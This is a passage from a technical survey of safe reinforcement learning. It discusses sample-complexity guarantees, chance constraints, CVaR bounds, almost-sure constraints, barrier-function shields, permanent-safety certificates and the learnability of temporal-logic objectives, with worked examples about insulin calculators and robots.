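The algorithm has to estimate g and its gradient from a limited number of episodes. Let M be the number of parameters in the policy, B the largest size that one episode's estimate of any entry of the gradient can have, and e the sampling error the user will accept. For each update to succeed with probability 1 − δ, the number of episodes must be at least

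2M × B² × ln(4M/δ) / e²

A similar but usually smaller number is enough for g itself. If the first policy is safe, then with probability at least 1 − Kδ over K updates, g never rises above

bias in g + e + (√M × bias in gradient + e)² / (2α(β − Lh))

where L measures how quickly the gradient of g changes and h is the largest step size. More episodes reduce e, but they do not reduce the two biases, which come from the shortcuts that practical algorithms take to reduce noise. A user who knew the biases could tighten the limit by this amount and so keep every policy within the original limit.

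Mestres and colleagues trained a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation to walk, squat and crawl, with limits on its height and, for walking, its tilt and balance. They also trained a small Crazyflie drone to fly between targets while staying at least 10 centimetres from moving obstacles and the edge of the arena. In simulation, the policies broke the limits in far fewer episodes than policies trained with PPO, a widely used algorithm without constraints, and earned comparable rewards in walking and flying. PPO with a penalty for harm did about as well at squatting, but only with the right penalty weight, which depended heavily on the task. The policies then ran on the real robots without further training, and the drone avoided obstacles that approached it.

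However, none of these policies trained on the probability of harm. Mestres and colleagues found that the whole-episode constraint tended to stall learning, possibly because its signal is so sparse. They replaced it with a discounted count of unsafe steps, smoothed so that the cost rises as the robot approaches the limit. They also work out how much discounting weakens the conversion to a probability. If an episode has T + 1 steps, the guaranteed bound on the probability of harm rises from ε to

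ε × (1 + γ⁻¹ + γ⁻² + … + γ⁻ᵀ) / (T + 1)

The humanoid's episodes had 500 steps, with γ = 0.99 and ε = 10%, so the bound is about 300%, which guarantees nothing. For the drone, with 1,000 steps and ε = 5%, it is over 11,000%. Mestres and colleagues describe a correction that restores the guarantee, but it would make the humanoid's limit about 30 times stricter.

The other guarantees are no more useful for the experiments. The squatting policy has more than 160,000 parameters between its hidden layers alone. If each entry of the gradient estimate lies between −1 and 1, and the user accepts an error of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula requires more than 500 million episodes for a single update. The actual updates used 4,096 simulated robots for about half a second each. The humanoid experiments also set α to 0.00002, so even with no bias, an error of 0.1 allows g to rise to at least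 250, which is more than the maximum possible discounted cost of 100.

Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not meet the conditions on episodes and step sizes, that they have no tight estimates of the biases, and that the robots were much safer in practice than the theory guarantees. The experiments are good evidence that the method works, but the theorems do not explain why it worked on these robots.

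A guarantee for the finished policy alone is much easier to obtain. If the drone completed 59 independent flights without breaking its limits, the binomial bound would show with 95% confidence that it breaks them in at most 5% of flights under the same conditions. The bound would not cover the policies that the algorithm ran during training, but those ran only in simulation, where a crash injures nobody.

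### What a probability ignores

Unlike a limit on expected cost, a chance constraint can distinguish between policies A, B and C. C ranks safest because it has the lowest probability of harm, and with ε = 0.5% it is the only policy that counts as safe. The ranking and the number of test episodes stay the same whether the user scores C's bad day as 100 or 10,000. For this constraint, 598 harm-free days are enough, compared with the 6 million days that Hoeffding's inequality required for C's average cost.

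But C also causes the most severe harm, and the constraint does not account for severity. A training algorithm can therefore make a policy look safer by replacing frequent mild harms with rarer severe ones.

Users can reduce this problem by setting separate limits for different levels of harm. For example, they could allow a cost of 1 or more on at most 10% of days, 10 or more on at most 1%, and 100 or more on at most 0.01%. A and B would meet all three limits, and C would break the last. Users again have to decide which harms belong at which level, but not how many mild harms equal a severe one. The strictest limit determines how much data the test needs, and testing a limit of 0.01% takes about 30,000 days without a severe harm. Within the top level, the constraint still treats costs of 100 and 10,000 as the same.

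## Limits on the severity of harm

A user who cares about the severity of harm as well as its frequency needs a constraint on how much harm occurs in a policy's worst episodes.

### Value at risk, CVaR and the worst case

The user chooses a **tail fraction**, α, the share of episodes that count as the worst, such as 1%. (Earlier sections used α for other quantities.) The **value at risk** is the lowest number that the cost exceeds in at most a fraction α of episodes. At α = 1%, this quantile separates the worst 1% of episodes from the rest. The **conditional value at risk**, or CVaR, is the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes. The **worst case** is the highest cost the policy can incur.

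For policy C, the worst 1% of days consists of the 0.1% that cost 100 and another 0.9% that cost nothing, so its CVaR is 10. (Many texts describe CVaR as the average cost beyond the value at risk. This is correct for continuous costs, but for C it would give 100.)

| Policy | Value at risk, 1% | Value at risk, 0.1% | CVaR, 10% | CVaR, 1% | CVaR, 0.1% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
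| B | 0 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 100 |

Whether a policy counts as safe depends on α. With a limit of 20 on CVaR, all three policies are safe at α = 1%, but C is unsafe at 0.1%. B and C have the same CVaR at 1%, and all three have the same CVaR at 10%, because the tail then includes all of each policy's harm. CVaR equals the expected cost at α = 100% and approaches the worst case as α shrinks towards zero. Translating α into calendar time may help the user. For a patient, the worst 1% of days is three or four days a year, and the worst 0.1% is about one day every three years.

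### The case for CVaR

A limit on value at risk is a chance constraint in another form. The value at risk is at most x exactly when the cost exceeds x in at most a fraction α of episodes, so a user can test the limit by counting the episodes that exceed x. Like other chance constraints, it ignores how large the costs beyond the quantile are. If the cost of C's bad day rose from 100 to 10,000, C's value at risk at 1% would still be 0, while its CVaR would rise from 10 to 1,000. CVaR is never below the value at risk, so a limit of x on CVaR also guarantees that the cost exceeds x in at most a fraction α of episodes.

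The other standard argument concerns how risks combine. In 1999, Philippe Artzner and colleagues proposed four requirements for a measure of risk, and Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson (2020), in *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk*, describe a measure that meets all four as coherent:

- **Monotonicity:** if one policy never costs less than another, its risk is at least as high.
- **Translation:** adding a fixed cost to every episode adds the same amount to the risk.
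- **Homogeneity:** doubling every cost doubles the risk.
- **Subadditivity:** the risk of two systems together is at most the sum of their separate risks.

CVaR meets all four, but value at risk fails the last. Suppose 11 patients use policy C independently. Each patient's value at risk at 1% is 0, so the separate figures add up to 0. But at least one patient has a bad day on 1.1% of days, so the value at risk of their total cost is 100. The patients' separate CVaRs add up to 110, while the CVaR of their total cost is about 101. A hospital can therefore set a limit on total CVaR and divide it among departments, as it could with averages, although the sum may overstate the combined risk.

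CVaR can also be interpreted as the highest expected cost under any reweighting of episodes that makes none of them more than 1/α times as likely. This follows from what Mhammedi and colleagues call CVaR's dual representation. If a policy has a CVaR of 10 at α = 1%, its expected cost will stay at or below 10 even if conditions change, as long as no episode becomes more than 100 times as likely as before.

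In *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees*, Pariente and Indelman (2026) consider chance constraints and CVaR complementary. A chance constraint suits a robot that must stay out of certain places, while CVaR suits a trader who cares about the total loss and has no particular set of asset prices to avoid.

### The case against CVaR

The coherence requirements come from finance, and they are less obviously right for injuries. Homogeneity implies that a harm ten times as large is exactly ten times as risky, which someone who fears catastrophes out of proportion to their size would deny. Subadditivity reflects the idea that spreading money over several investments should not increase risk, but a patient in a coma does not benefit when other patients do well.

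CVaR also does not depend on how often harm occurs outside the worst fraction α of outcomes. A policy that causes harm of size 1 every day has the same CVaR at 1% as policy A, which causes that harm on one day in 10. A user who cares about both frequent and severe harm needs a second constraint, for example on the average harm.

A CVaR limit also makes a policy harder to optimise than a limit on expected cost does. Under an expected-cost limit, any mixture of two safe policies is safe, and multiplier methods rely on this. A CVaR limit doesn't guarantee it. Suppose the limit is 5 at α = 1%. One policy costs exactly 5 every day, and another costs 10 on 0.5% of days and nothing on the rest. Both have a CVaR of 5, so both are safe. If a coin flip chooses between them each morning, the worst 1% of days consists of 0.25% that cost 10 and 0.75% that cost 5, so the mixture has a CVaR of 6.25 and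 exceeds the limit.

### A test for a limit on CVaR

A safety test needs an upper bound on CVaR, but CVaR is not an ordinary average, because the data must also show which episodes belong to the tail. A formula from Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000) gets around this:

CVaR = min over t of { t + E[(cost − t)⁺] / α }

Here t is a threshold, and (cost − t)⁺ is the amount by which the cost exceeds t, or 0 if it doesn't. For policy A at α = 1%, t = 0 gives 0.1/0.01 = 10, and t = 1 gives 1 + 0 = 1, which is the minimum. For policy C, t = 0 gives 10, and any higher t gives more.

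For any threshold t, the quantity t + E[(cost − t)⁺]/α is at least the CVaR. An episode's cost is at most t plus its excess over t, so the CVaR is at most t plus the average excess in the worst fraction α of episodes. The total excess in those episodes is at most the total in all episodes, so their average excess is at most E[(cost − t)⁺]/α. When t equals the value at risk, all the excess is in the worst fraction, and the quantity equals the CVaR.

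Every fixed t therefore gives a valid upper bound, and a poor choice only makes the bound looser. This leads to a test in two parts:

1. Use the candidate data to choose a policy and a threshold t, such as the estimated value at risk.
2. For each episode in the safety data, compute Z = t + (cost − t)⁺/α. Let the policy through only if an upper confidence bound on the average of Z is at most the limit.

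Choosing t from the safety data would bring back the selection problem, so it requires a correction. *Risk-Averse Stochastic Convex Bandit* (2018) proves an error bound for that case, with an extra factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of episodes.

If costs lie between 0 and b, the range of Z is (b − t)/α. With Hoeffding's inequality, the number of safety episodes needed for a given margin of error is

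m = (b − t)² × ln(1/δ) / (2α² × margin²)

Because α² is in the denominator, small tails require very many days of testing. For policy C with α = 1%, t = 0, b = 100 and a limit of 15, the true CVaR is 10, so the margin can be at most 5, and with δ = 5% the test needs about 6 million days. With t = 0, Z is 100 times the cost, so this test is the earlier test of C's average with every number multiplied by 100. For the same margin and range, a tail fraction of 0.1% would require 600 million days.

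### Sharper bounds

As with averages, Bernstein's inequality can reduce the amount of data needed. If t is close to the value at risk, only about a fraction α of episodes exceed t. The variance of Z is then at most about (b − t)²/α, so the number of episodes needed grows roughly as 1/α instead of 1/α².

The second part of the test can also use a betting method. For each possible value of the average, a hypothetical gambler starts with one dollar and places bets that would be fair if that value were correct. If it is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of finishing with at least 20 dollars, so the user can reject every value for which the gambler finishes with that much. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) notes that the Hoeffding and Bernstein intervals are special cases of this approach, each with its own rule for how much to bet.

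Other researchers have bounded CVaR directly. David Brown's 2007 upper bound also requires a number of episodes that grows as 1/α, but his proof assumes a continuous cost distribution, which excludes A, B and C. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (2023) gives results for any bounded cost, continuous or not.

Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, don't require continuity either, and their bound needs no choice of t. Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, rewrote it in a form that is easier to interpret. Let u = √(ln(1/δ)/2n), where n is the number of episodes. If u is below α, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

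CVaR at α ≤ (1 − u/α) × (sample CVaR at α − u) + (u/α) × b

The bound adjusts the sample as if a further fraction u of all episodes had the maximum cost, b. If u is α or more, these imagined episodes fill the whole tail and the bound equals b, which the user already knew. At δ = 5%, getting u below α takes about 15,000 episodes for α = 1% and 1.5 million for α = 0.1%.

Mhammedi and colleagues combine the 1/α growth with a margin that depends on the CVaR instead of the largest possible cost, so their bound is tightest for policies with mild tails. The table shows how many days each method would need to establish that C's CVaR at 1% is at most 15, if the sample matched the true distribution.

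| Method | Days needed |
|---|---|
| Two-part test, Hoeffding | 6 million |
| Thomas and Learned-Miller | 6 million |
| Brown, if C's costs were continuous | 820,000 |
| Mhammedi and colleagues | 74,000 |
| Two-part test, Bernstein with sample variance | 59,000 |

Thomas and Learned-Miller found that their upper bound was tighter than Brown's in most of their experiments, but it does worse when harm is rare and severe. The two-part test also needs extra data to choose t.

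All of these methods require the user to know b, the highest possible cost. Thomas and Learned-Miller's paper originally claimed that their upper bound did not depend on b. *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata* (Thomas, 2020) corrected this, stating that the bound depends on the highest possible cost and not on the lowest. The correction matters because the highest cost is what a user is least likely to know. Raising b from 100 to 1,000 as a precaution multiplies the second term of the bound by 10.

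When costs have no known maximum, the user can instead assume that the probability of extreme costs falls quickly as the costs grow, at least as fast as under a normal or exponential distribution. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) and Mhammedi and colleagues derive bounds under such assumptions. But the user still has to guess the shape of the tail, because a sample of ordinary days provides little evidence of how quickly the probability of disaster falls.

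### One confidence band for every measure

A user may want to check several measures of harm. Testing each one separately means dividing δ among them. Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, avoid this by bounding the whole distribution of outcomes first. Translated from rewards to costs, their method works as follows:

1. Choose several cost levels, called key points.
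2. At each key point, estimate the probability that the new policy's cost is at or below that level. With data from an old policy, this is the average over all recorded episodes of the importance weight, counting it as 0 for episodes above the level. Compute a confidence interval for each probability, with failure probabilities that add up to δ.
3. Join the intervals into a band. The probability of a cost at or below a level can't fall as the level rises, so the intervals at the key points also limit the probabilities between them.
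4. For each measure, find the distribution inside the band that gives the highest value.

If the true distribution lies inside the band, all these upper bounds are correct. The bounds on the mean, and on the quantiles and CVaR for every value of α, therefore hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ, however many the user computes.

When the data come from the policy under test, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a band directly. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all cost levels at once, the true probability of a cost at or below a given level is at most u lower than the corresponding share in the sample. Thomas and Learned-Miller's bound follows from this band.

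Suppose 60,000 days of policy C include 60 harmful days. Then u is 0.5%, and the most harmful distribution in the band has a cost of 100 on 0.6% of days. A single key point at a cost of 0 gives a tighter bound. The exact binomial bound from the previous section shows that at most 0.124% of days are harmful, and in the worst case all of those cost 100.

| Measure for policy C | True value | Bound from the constant-width band | Bound from one key point at 0 |
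|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Value at risk, 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR, 5% | 2 | 12 | 2.5 |
| CVaR, 1% | 10 | 60 | 12 |
| CVaR, 0.1% | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The constant-width band is loose because it allows an error of 0.5 percentage points everywhere, including in the tail, where the true probability is only 0.1%. With the single key point, about 17,000 days would be enough to establish that the CVaR at 1% is at most 15, which is fewer days than any method in the previous table requires. This works well because all of C's harmful days have the maximum cost. For a policy with many mild harms and few severe ones, the user would need more key points, each with a share of δ.

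Chandak and colleagues tested their method on a diabetes simulator, a recommender system and a navigation task, with 30 trials of each. Their bounds on the mean were competitive with those from an existing method designed only for means, and their bounds on the variance often needed a tenth of the data that a specialised method did. Bounds on CVaR and the variance took more data to tighten than bounds on the median. The method also has the limitations of importance sampling.

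The band can also allow for differences between test and real conditions. If the two cost distributions differ by at most w at every cost level, Chandak and colleagues widen the band by w. Pariente and Indelman (2025) work out the effect on CVaR. Suppose policy C's costs come from a simulator, and the share of real days at or below any cost is within 0.2 percentage points of the simulated share. Up to 0.3% of real days could then cost 100, so the CVaR at 1% could be 30 instead of 10. If w is as large as α, the simulator provides no useful upper bound on CVaR. A user who cares about the worst 0.1% of days therefore needs a simulator accurate to better than 0.1 percentage points, and few people could justify claiming that a simulator matches a real patient that closely.

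Their 2026 paper uses the same idea to speed up planning. An agent that can't observe its full situation often simulates the results of its actions, which is slow when the model is detailed. Pariente and Indelman replace the detailed model with a simpler one and compute upper and lower bounds on the detailed model's CVaR. The agent can then discard an action if even its lower bound is worse than another action's upper bound. In their simulated tasks, this made planning substantially faster, and the bounds reliably separated safe policies from dangerous ones.

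### Who decides how bad each harm is

All these calculations assume that harms have meaningful sizes, but a quantile or a worst case needs only an ordering. If everyone agrees that severe hypoglycaemia is worse than moderate, and moderate worse than mild, a user can require that severe episodes occur on at most 0.05% of days. This requirement is the same whether the three levels are scored 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 10 and 10,000. CVaR takes an average, so it also depends on the distances between the levels.

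Which of two policies has the lower CVaR can depend on how the harms are scored. Suppose that on their worst 1% of days, one insulin calculator always causes moderate hypoglycaemia, while another causes mild hypoglycaemia 90% of the time and severe hypoglycaemia 10% of the time. If mild scores 1 and moderate scores 10, the first calculator has a CVaR of 10. The second has a CVaR of 5.9 if severe scores 50, which makes it the safer of the two by this measure, but 20.9 if severe scores 200, which makes it the more dangerous.

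Research on safe reinforcement learning often skips this step. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues define utility as a number that the user assigns to each transition, with higher numbers for preferable ones. That definition gives only an ordering, but averaging the numbers makes sense only if the distances between them are meaningful. Labels of 0 and 1 avoid the problem, but they make CVaR equal to the probability of harm divided by α, up to a maximum of 1, so a limit on CVaR adds nothing to a chance constraint.

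The insulin cost function from the first section can give a normal day the same score as a day with a medical emergency, so it is a poor scale for severity. The framework of Thomas and colleagues lets the user replace that function, but someone still has to supply a better one.

No single person is well placed to set a scale for the severity of harm. A doctor knows how likely a given glucose level is to cause confusion or a seizure, but not how much a particular patient would mind a seizure compared with a month of shaky afternoons. The patient can judge that, although someone who has never had a severe episode may judge it badly. A regulator that compares calculators needs one scale for everyone, and could base it on patient surveys, as health economists do when they compare the burden of different diseases. It would be sensible for doctors to translate readings into outcomes and for patients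 to weigh those outcomes. The hospital or regulator should then fix the scale before anyone tests a policy, because a developer who chose it afterwards could pick one that lets the policy pass.

People who disagree about how to score the severity of a harm may still agree on which policy is safer. In the example above, the first calculator is safer whenever severe hypoglycaemia scores more than 91, so a patient who scores it 200 and a doctor who scores it 1,000 can both choose that calculator. If their scores fall on opposite sides of 91, more data on the two calculators will not resolve the dispute.

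## Rules that must never be broken

A rule with no exceptions avoids part of this dispute, because nobody has to say how much worse one violation is than another. A patient might simply demand that glucose never fall below 40 mg/dL. An **almost-sure constraint** is a condition that must hold with probability 1, which makes it a chance constraint with ε set to zero. It can apply to the total cost of an episode or to the cost at every step:

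- total cost: Pr(c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ≤ d) = 1
- every step: Pr(c_t ≤ d) = 1 for every step t

A limit on total cost suits harms that build up, such as a worker's exposure to radiation. A limit at every step suits a car's speed, and this limit can change from step to step, as speed limits do along a road.

With a limit of 10 on each day's cost, policies A and B are safe and C is not. C would still be unsafe if its bad day came once in a million years. (Probability 1 is not quite the same as "always". A fair coin could in principle land heads forever, but this has probability 0, so an almost-sure constraint ignores it.)

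Of the 46 entries in the table by Wachi and colleagues, 12 use almost-sure constraints, and ten of those limit the cost at each step. Nine of these ten are claimed to guarantee safety even during training, compared with only one of the 17 online methods for expected cost. The strictest definition seems to come with the strongest guarantees, which is surprising because data alone cannot support such a guarantee.

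### Why clean episodes never prove a rule

For a chance constraint, a user needs about 3/ε episodes, all without harm, to show with 95% confidence that the probability of harm is at most ε. A million such episodes would show only that the probability is at most about three in a million, and no finite number of episodes can bring that bound to zero.

A different test would not help. Suppose a test approves a policy with probability q whenever all n episodes are clean. A policy with a tiny but positive p produces n clean episodes almost every time, so the test approves it with probability close to q. That policy breaks the rule, so q can be at most δ. With δ = 5%, the test could approve a harmless policy at most 5% of the time, which a user could match by ignoring the data and approving one policy in 20 at random.

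A Bayesian can reach a high probability that harm will never happen only if the prior already gives "never" some probability. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 50% chance that harm is impossible, and otherwise considers every harm rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. After 1,000 episodes without harm, she would be 99.9% sure that harm is impossible. If her only alternative to "impossible" had been a harm rate of one in a million, the same episodes would leave her at about 50%.

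### Smoothness and a safe place to start

Certainty must therefore come from assumptions about the system. A designer may have a model that rules out some outcomes, or may know that the system responds smoothly, so that testing one action provides evidence about similar ones. For example, if each extra unit of insulin lowers the day's lowest glucose reading by at most 30 mg/dL, and six units left it at 100, seven units cannot take it below 70. A learner also needs at least one action that is safe to try first.

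Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, combine smoothness with a safe start. Their learner has no model of the system. It has a family of possible controls, such as sequences of steering directions, and knows at least one that is safe and ends where the system can be reset. It then repeats four steps:

1. Run one control many times, and estimate how often the system is in the safe region and how often it ends where a reset is possible.
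2. Extend these estimates to similar controls, with a margin of error that is larger for controls less like those already tried.
3. Admit every control whose estimates, minus the margin, meet the required levels of safety and resettability.
4. Among the admitted controls, run the one with the most uncertain estimates.

Brogat-Motte and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every control the learner runs meets the required safety level, 1 − ε. The user must supply a bound on how irregular the safety probability can be, because the margin in step 2 depends on that bound.

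This guarantee allows a tolerance. The safety level of a control is the lowest probability, at any time, that the system is safe at that time. It has the same weakness as any per-step limit, because even with a safety level of 90%, every trajectory could be unsafe at some point.

A safety limit also leaves the learner with poor predictions about the controls it isn't allowed to try. In a simulation of a vehicle crossing a patch of turbulence, Brogat-Motte and colleagues compared the predicted safety of 1,000 controls with their true safety. With ε = 10%, the mean squared error was 0.70, which is very poor for a quantity between 0 and 1. With no safety limit, it was 0.002.

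### Turning a total into a limit at each step

Under a limit on total cost, whether an action is acceptable depends on everything that has already happened in the episode. Wachi and colleagues explain how to handle this by tracking the **remaining budget**, b, a construction that builds on earlier work by Sootla and colleagues. The budget starts at the limit, and the algorithm updates it after each step:

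b₀ = d, and then b_{t+1} = (b_t − c_t) / γ

The cost at each step must be no more than the current budget. In this example, the limit is 10 and the costs over four steps are 3, 0, 5 and 2:

| Step | Cost | Budget before the step, γ = 1 | Budget before the step, γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 7 | 8.75 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 | 10.94 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 7.42 |
| End | – | 0 | 6.78 |

Without discounting, the agent can incur a cost of at most 2 at the fourth step. A cost of 3 would break both the limit for that step and the limit on the total.

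The two limits are equivalent in general. With γ = 1, the final budget is the limit minus the total cost. If every cost fits within the remaining budget, the final budget is at least 0, so the total is within the limit. Conversely, costs are never negative, so the running total never exceeds the final total. If the final total is within the limit, every cost must have fitted within the remaining budget. The same argument works for discounted totals.

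Discounting makes later harm count for less, so the budget can grow over time. In the last column, it is 10.94 before step 3, above the original limit of 10, even though the agent has already incurred a cost of 3. A user who wants the total cost to stay within 10 should set γ to 1.

The designer adds b to the state so that the policy can account for it. Every decision then depends only on the current state, as a Markov decision process requires. Wachi and colleagues consider limits at each step easier to work with than limits on totals, both in theory and in practice.

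Wachi and colleagues also apply the construction to limits on expected cost. Averaging turns the rule into E[c_t] ≤ E[b_t] at every step, but E[b_t] depends on the policy, so the designer can't set the step limits in advance. If the limit is 10, a policy with an expected cost of 3 at the first step has an expected budget of 7 at the second, while a policy with an expected first cost of 8 has 2.

Fixed limits on each step would not be equivalent to the limit on the total. Suppose episodes have two steps, and one policy has expected costs of 10 and 0 while another has 0 and 10. Both meet a total limit of 10, so fixed limits would have to allow 10 at each step. But they would then also allow a policy with an expected cost of 10 at both steps, for a total of 20. In the almost-sure version, the budget also varies, but the agent can calculate it from the costs so far. It can't do this with an expected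 budget, which is an average over episodes the agent never sees.

Even an agent that knows its budget can be forced to exceed it. If it reaches the fourth step with a budget of 2 and every available action costs at least 3, any action will break the limit. The agent has to avoid reaching such situations.

### Barrier functions and shields

A car travelling at 20 metres per second, with brakes that can slow it by 5 metres per second every second, needs 40 metres to stop. If it is 30 metres from a line that it must not cross, it has not broken the rule yet, but it will. A **barrier function** gives each state a number that is negative if the rule is already broken or the system can no longer be sure of keeping it. For the car, a suitable function is the margin left after braking:

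margin = distance to the line − speed² / 10

A **shield** is a program that checks each action before the system carries it out. With a barrier function, it works as follows:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The shield uses a model to predict the margin after that action, under the worst disturbance the model allows.
3. If the predicted margin is at least 0, the system carries out the action.
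4. Otherwise, the shield substitutes an action that keeps the margin at or above 0, such as full braking.

Suppose the car is 60 metres from the line, travelling at 20 metres per second, and the policy always proposes to hold that speed. After one second the car would be 40 metres away with a margin of 0, so the shield allows the action. Holding the speed for another second would leave 20 metres and a margin of −20, so the shield brakes instead. A second later, the car is 22.5 metres away at 15 metres per second and needs exactly 22.5 metres to stop. The shield keeps braking, and the car stops at the line.

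If the margin starts at or above 0 and no action takes it below 0, it never drops below 0. This argument requires a correct model but no data, so it fails if a wet road makes the brakes weaker than the model assumes.

Designers often require more than a margin of 0, because last-moment braking is harsh. They can require each new margin to be at least κ times the previous one, where κ is between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.5, the car's initial margin of 20 cannot fall below 10 in the first second. The shield would then start braking a second earlier, at about 2.3 metres per second squared.

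For a system with a finite number of states, a computer can find the safe ones without a formula. It lists every state that does not itself break the rule, then deletes any state where every action could lead outside the list, repeating this until no more can be deleted. In the remaining states, the shield permits only actions that cannot lead outside the list.

This procedure requires the designer to know which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. That is much less than a full model requires, but data can't establish it. A transition that has not occurred in 1,000 tries could still have a probability of 0.3%.

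The guarantee applies to the policy and the shield together. Without the shield, the policy might drive over the line, especially if it learned to drive with a shield that always braked for it.

### Safety with no end date

A guarantee that leaves a small, constant risk at each step can't last forever. With an independent 0.1% risk at each step, the chance of avoiding harm is less than 0.01% after 10,000 steps, and it approaches zero as the number of steps grows. Permanent safety is possible only if the risk falls toward zero. For example, if the risk started at 0.1% and halved at every step, the total risk would be at most 0.2%.

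*PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) shows when a system can stay safe forever despite random disturbances, such as gusts of wind. The system moves in discrete steps, and its designer knows the equations of motion and the range of possible disturbances, but not how likely each one is. The safe region is bounded and includes its edges, and the next state depends continuously on the current state and the disturbance. Wu and colleagues prove that some starting state has a positive chance of staying safe forever if and only if the safe region contains a set that the system, once inside, never leaves, whatever disturbances occur.

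If there is no such set, some sequence of random disturbances can push the system out of the region from any state. Because the region is bounded and the motion is continuous, there is a number N such that, wherever the system is, it leaves within N steps with at least some fixed positive probability. The system faces that risk again in every block of N steps, so it eventually leaves with probability 1.

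This suggests aiming for a set that the system never leaves. The designer has to ensure only that the system is likely to get there safely, which takes a limited number of steps. The method has three parts:

1. Compute a target set, using a barrier function that satisfies the κ condition for every disturbance in the range.
2. Find a progress score that is at most 0 outside the safe region and, until the system reaches the target, grows by at least a fixed factor, r, at each step. The search checks this growth only for a random sample of disturbances.
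3. Use the score to bound the number of steps needed to reach the target. If the score starts at β and can be no higher than H outside the target, the system arrives within K steps, where K is log(H/β) / log(r), rounded down, plus 1.

For example, if r is 1.2 and the score can at most double before the system reaches the target, K is 4.

The sample in part 2 must contain at least (2/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + m) disturbances, where m is the number of adjustable coefficients in the score. With confidence 1 − δ, the score then grows as required with probability at least 1 − ε at each step, from every certified state. The probability of staying safe forever is therefore at least (1 − ε)^K. With ε = 3% and K = 4, this is 89%. K counts only the steps before the system reaches the target, so the bound doesn't get worse as the system keeps running.

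Wu and colleagues tested the method with ε = 3% and δ = 0.1%. In their first example, the largest possible target covered only 10% of the safe region, but the method certified starting states in 87% of it. From one of those states, the probability of permanent safety was at least 94%. With an earlier method that allowed a 3% risk at every step, the guaranteed probability of safety fell below 5% after 100 steps. But the bound was much weaker for many starting states. In a six-dimensional example, over 70% of the region had at least a 50% chance of permanent safety, but only 19% had at least an 80% chance.

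The bounds also appear conservative. In simulations of another example, the score grew as required more than 99.6% of the time, although the guarantee needed only 97%.

The guarantee of permanent safety still depends on disturbances staying within the assumed range. The first example needed about 1,500 sampled disturbances. Even if all of them fell within that range, the 3/n bound would allow a chance of up to 0.2% at every step that a disturbance falls outside it. That would bring back the constant risk that the target set was supposed to eliminate.

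### Writing rules in temporal logic

Some rules are about the order of events rather than their cost. A designer might require a robot never to enter a pit and eventually to reach its charger. **Linear temporal logic** provides a precise notation for such rules:

G ¬pit ∧ F charger

G means "always", F means "eventually", X means "at the next step", U means "until", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". For example, F G up requires a pendulum to reach a point after which it stays upright forever. A trajectory either satisfies a formula or violates it, and the learner searches for the policy most likely to satisfy it. Researchers use this notation partly because it is difficult to design a reward that produces the right behaviour.

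However, learning to satisfy such a formula can be impossible. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that a learner can efficiently guarantee a nearly optimal policy only for formulas that can always be decided within a fixed number of steps. "The robot avoids the pit for 100 steps" is such a formula, while G ¬pit and F charger are not. The guarantee requires that, in every environment, the policy's chance of satisfying the formula is within a chosen distance of the best possible, with probability at least 1 − δ.

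A small example, adapted from theirs, shows why. A robot in a hallway must pull one of two identical levers at each step. Each pull of the good lever opens a door to the charger with probability p, and each pull of the bad one opens a trapdoor to the pit with the same probability. Otherwise nothing happens. Once the robot reaches the charger or the pit, it can't leave.

A robot that always pulls the good lever reaches the charger with probability 1, and one that always pulls the bad lever never does. But the robot can't tell the levers apart until a door opens. If p is one in a million, there is a 99% chance that no door opens in 10,000 practice pulls, and the robot then has to guess.

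Yang and colleagues show that the learner needs at least ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p) practice pulls. For δ = 5%, this is about 2.3/p, which is 2,300 pulls if p is one in 1,000 and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Because p is unknown, no fixed number of pulls is enough. The rule "never enter the pit" has the same problem, because repeatedly pulling the bad lever eventually leads to the pit with probability 1, while pulling the good lever never does.

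The theorem concerns guarantees that cover every environment, so a learner may still do well in an environment where p is large. Yang and colleagues ran several existing algorithms on this problem with values of p from 0.1 to 0.001, and the algorithms needed many more samples as p fell. A user who doesn't know p therefore can't tell whether an algorithm has trained on enough samples.

### Making the rules learnable

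The simplest remedy is a finite horizon. Suppose the robot only has to avoid the pit for 1,000 steps. If p is one in a million, the bad lever sends it there in 0.1% of runs, so a wrong guess adds little risk. If p is large enough to matter, the robot will soon see one of the doors open during practice. But the rule no longer applies after step 1,000.

Discounting has a similar effect without a sharp cut-off, since violations far in the future count for very little. Several algorithms learn from a relaxed version of the formula, which approaches the original as a parameter similar to the discount factor approaches its limit. Yang and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that these relaxed versions are learnable for any fixed value of that parameter.

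A designer who wants to keep the infinite horizon can instead assume a minimum transition probability, as Brázdil and colleagues did in 2014. Suppose every possible transition has a probability of at least 1%. If a transition does not occur in 299 tries, the learner can conclude with 95% confidence that it is impossible. For a system with 1,000 state–action pairs, trying each pair about 1,450 times is enough to find every possible transition with 95% confidence.

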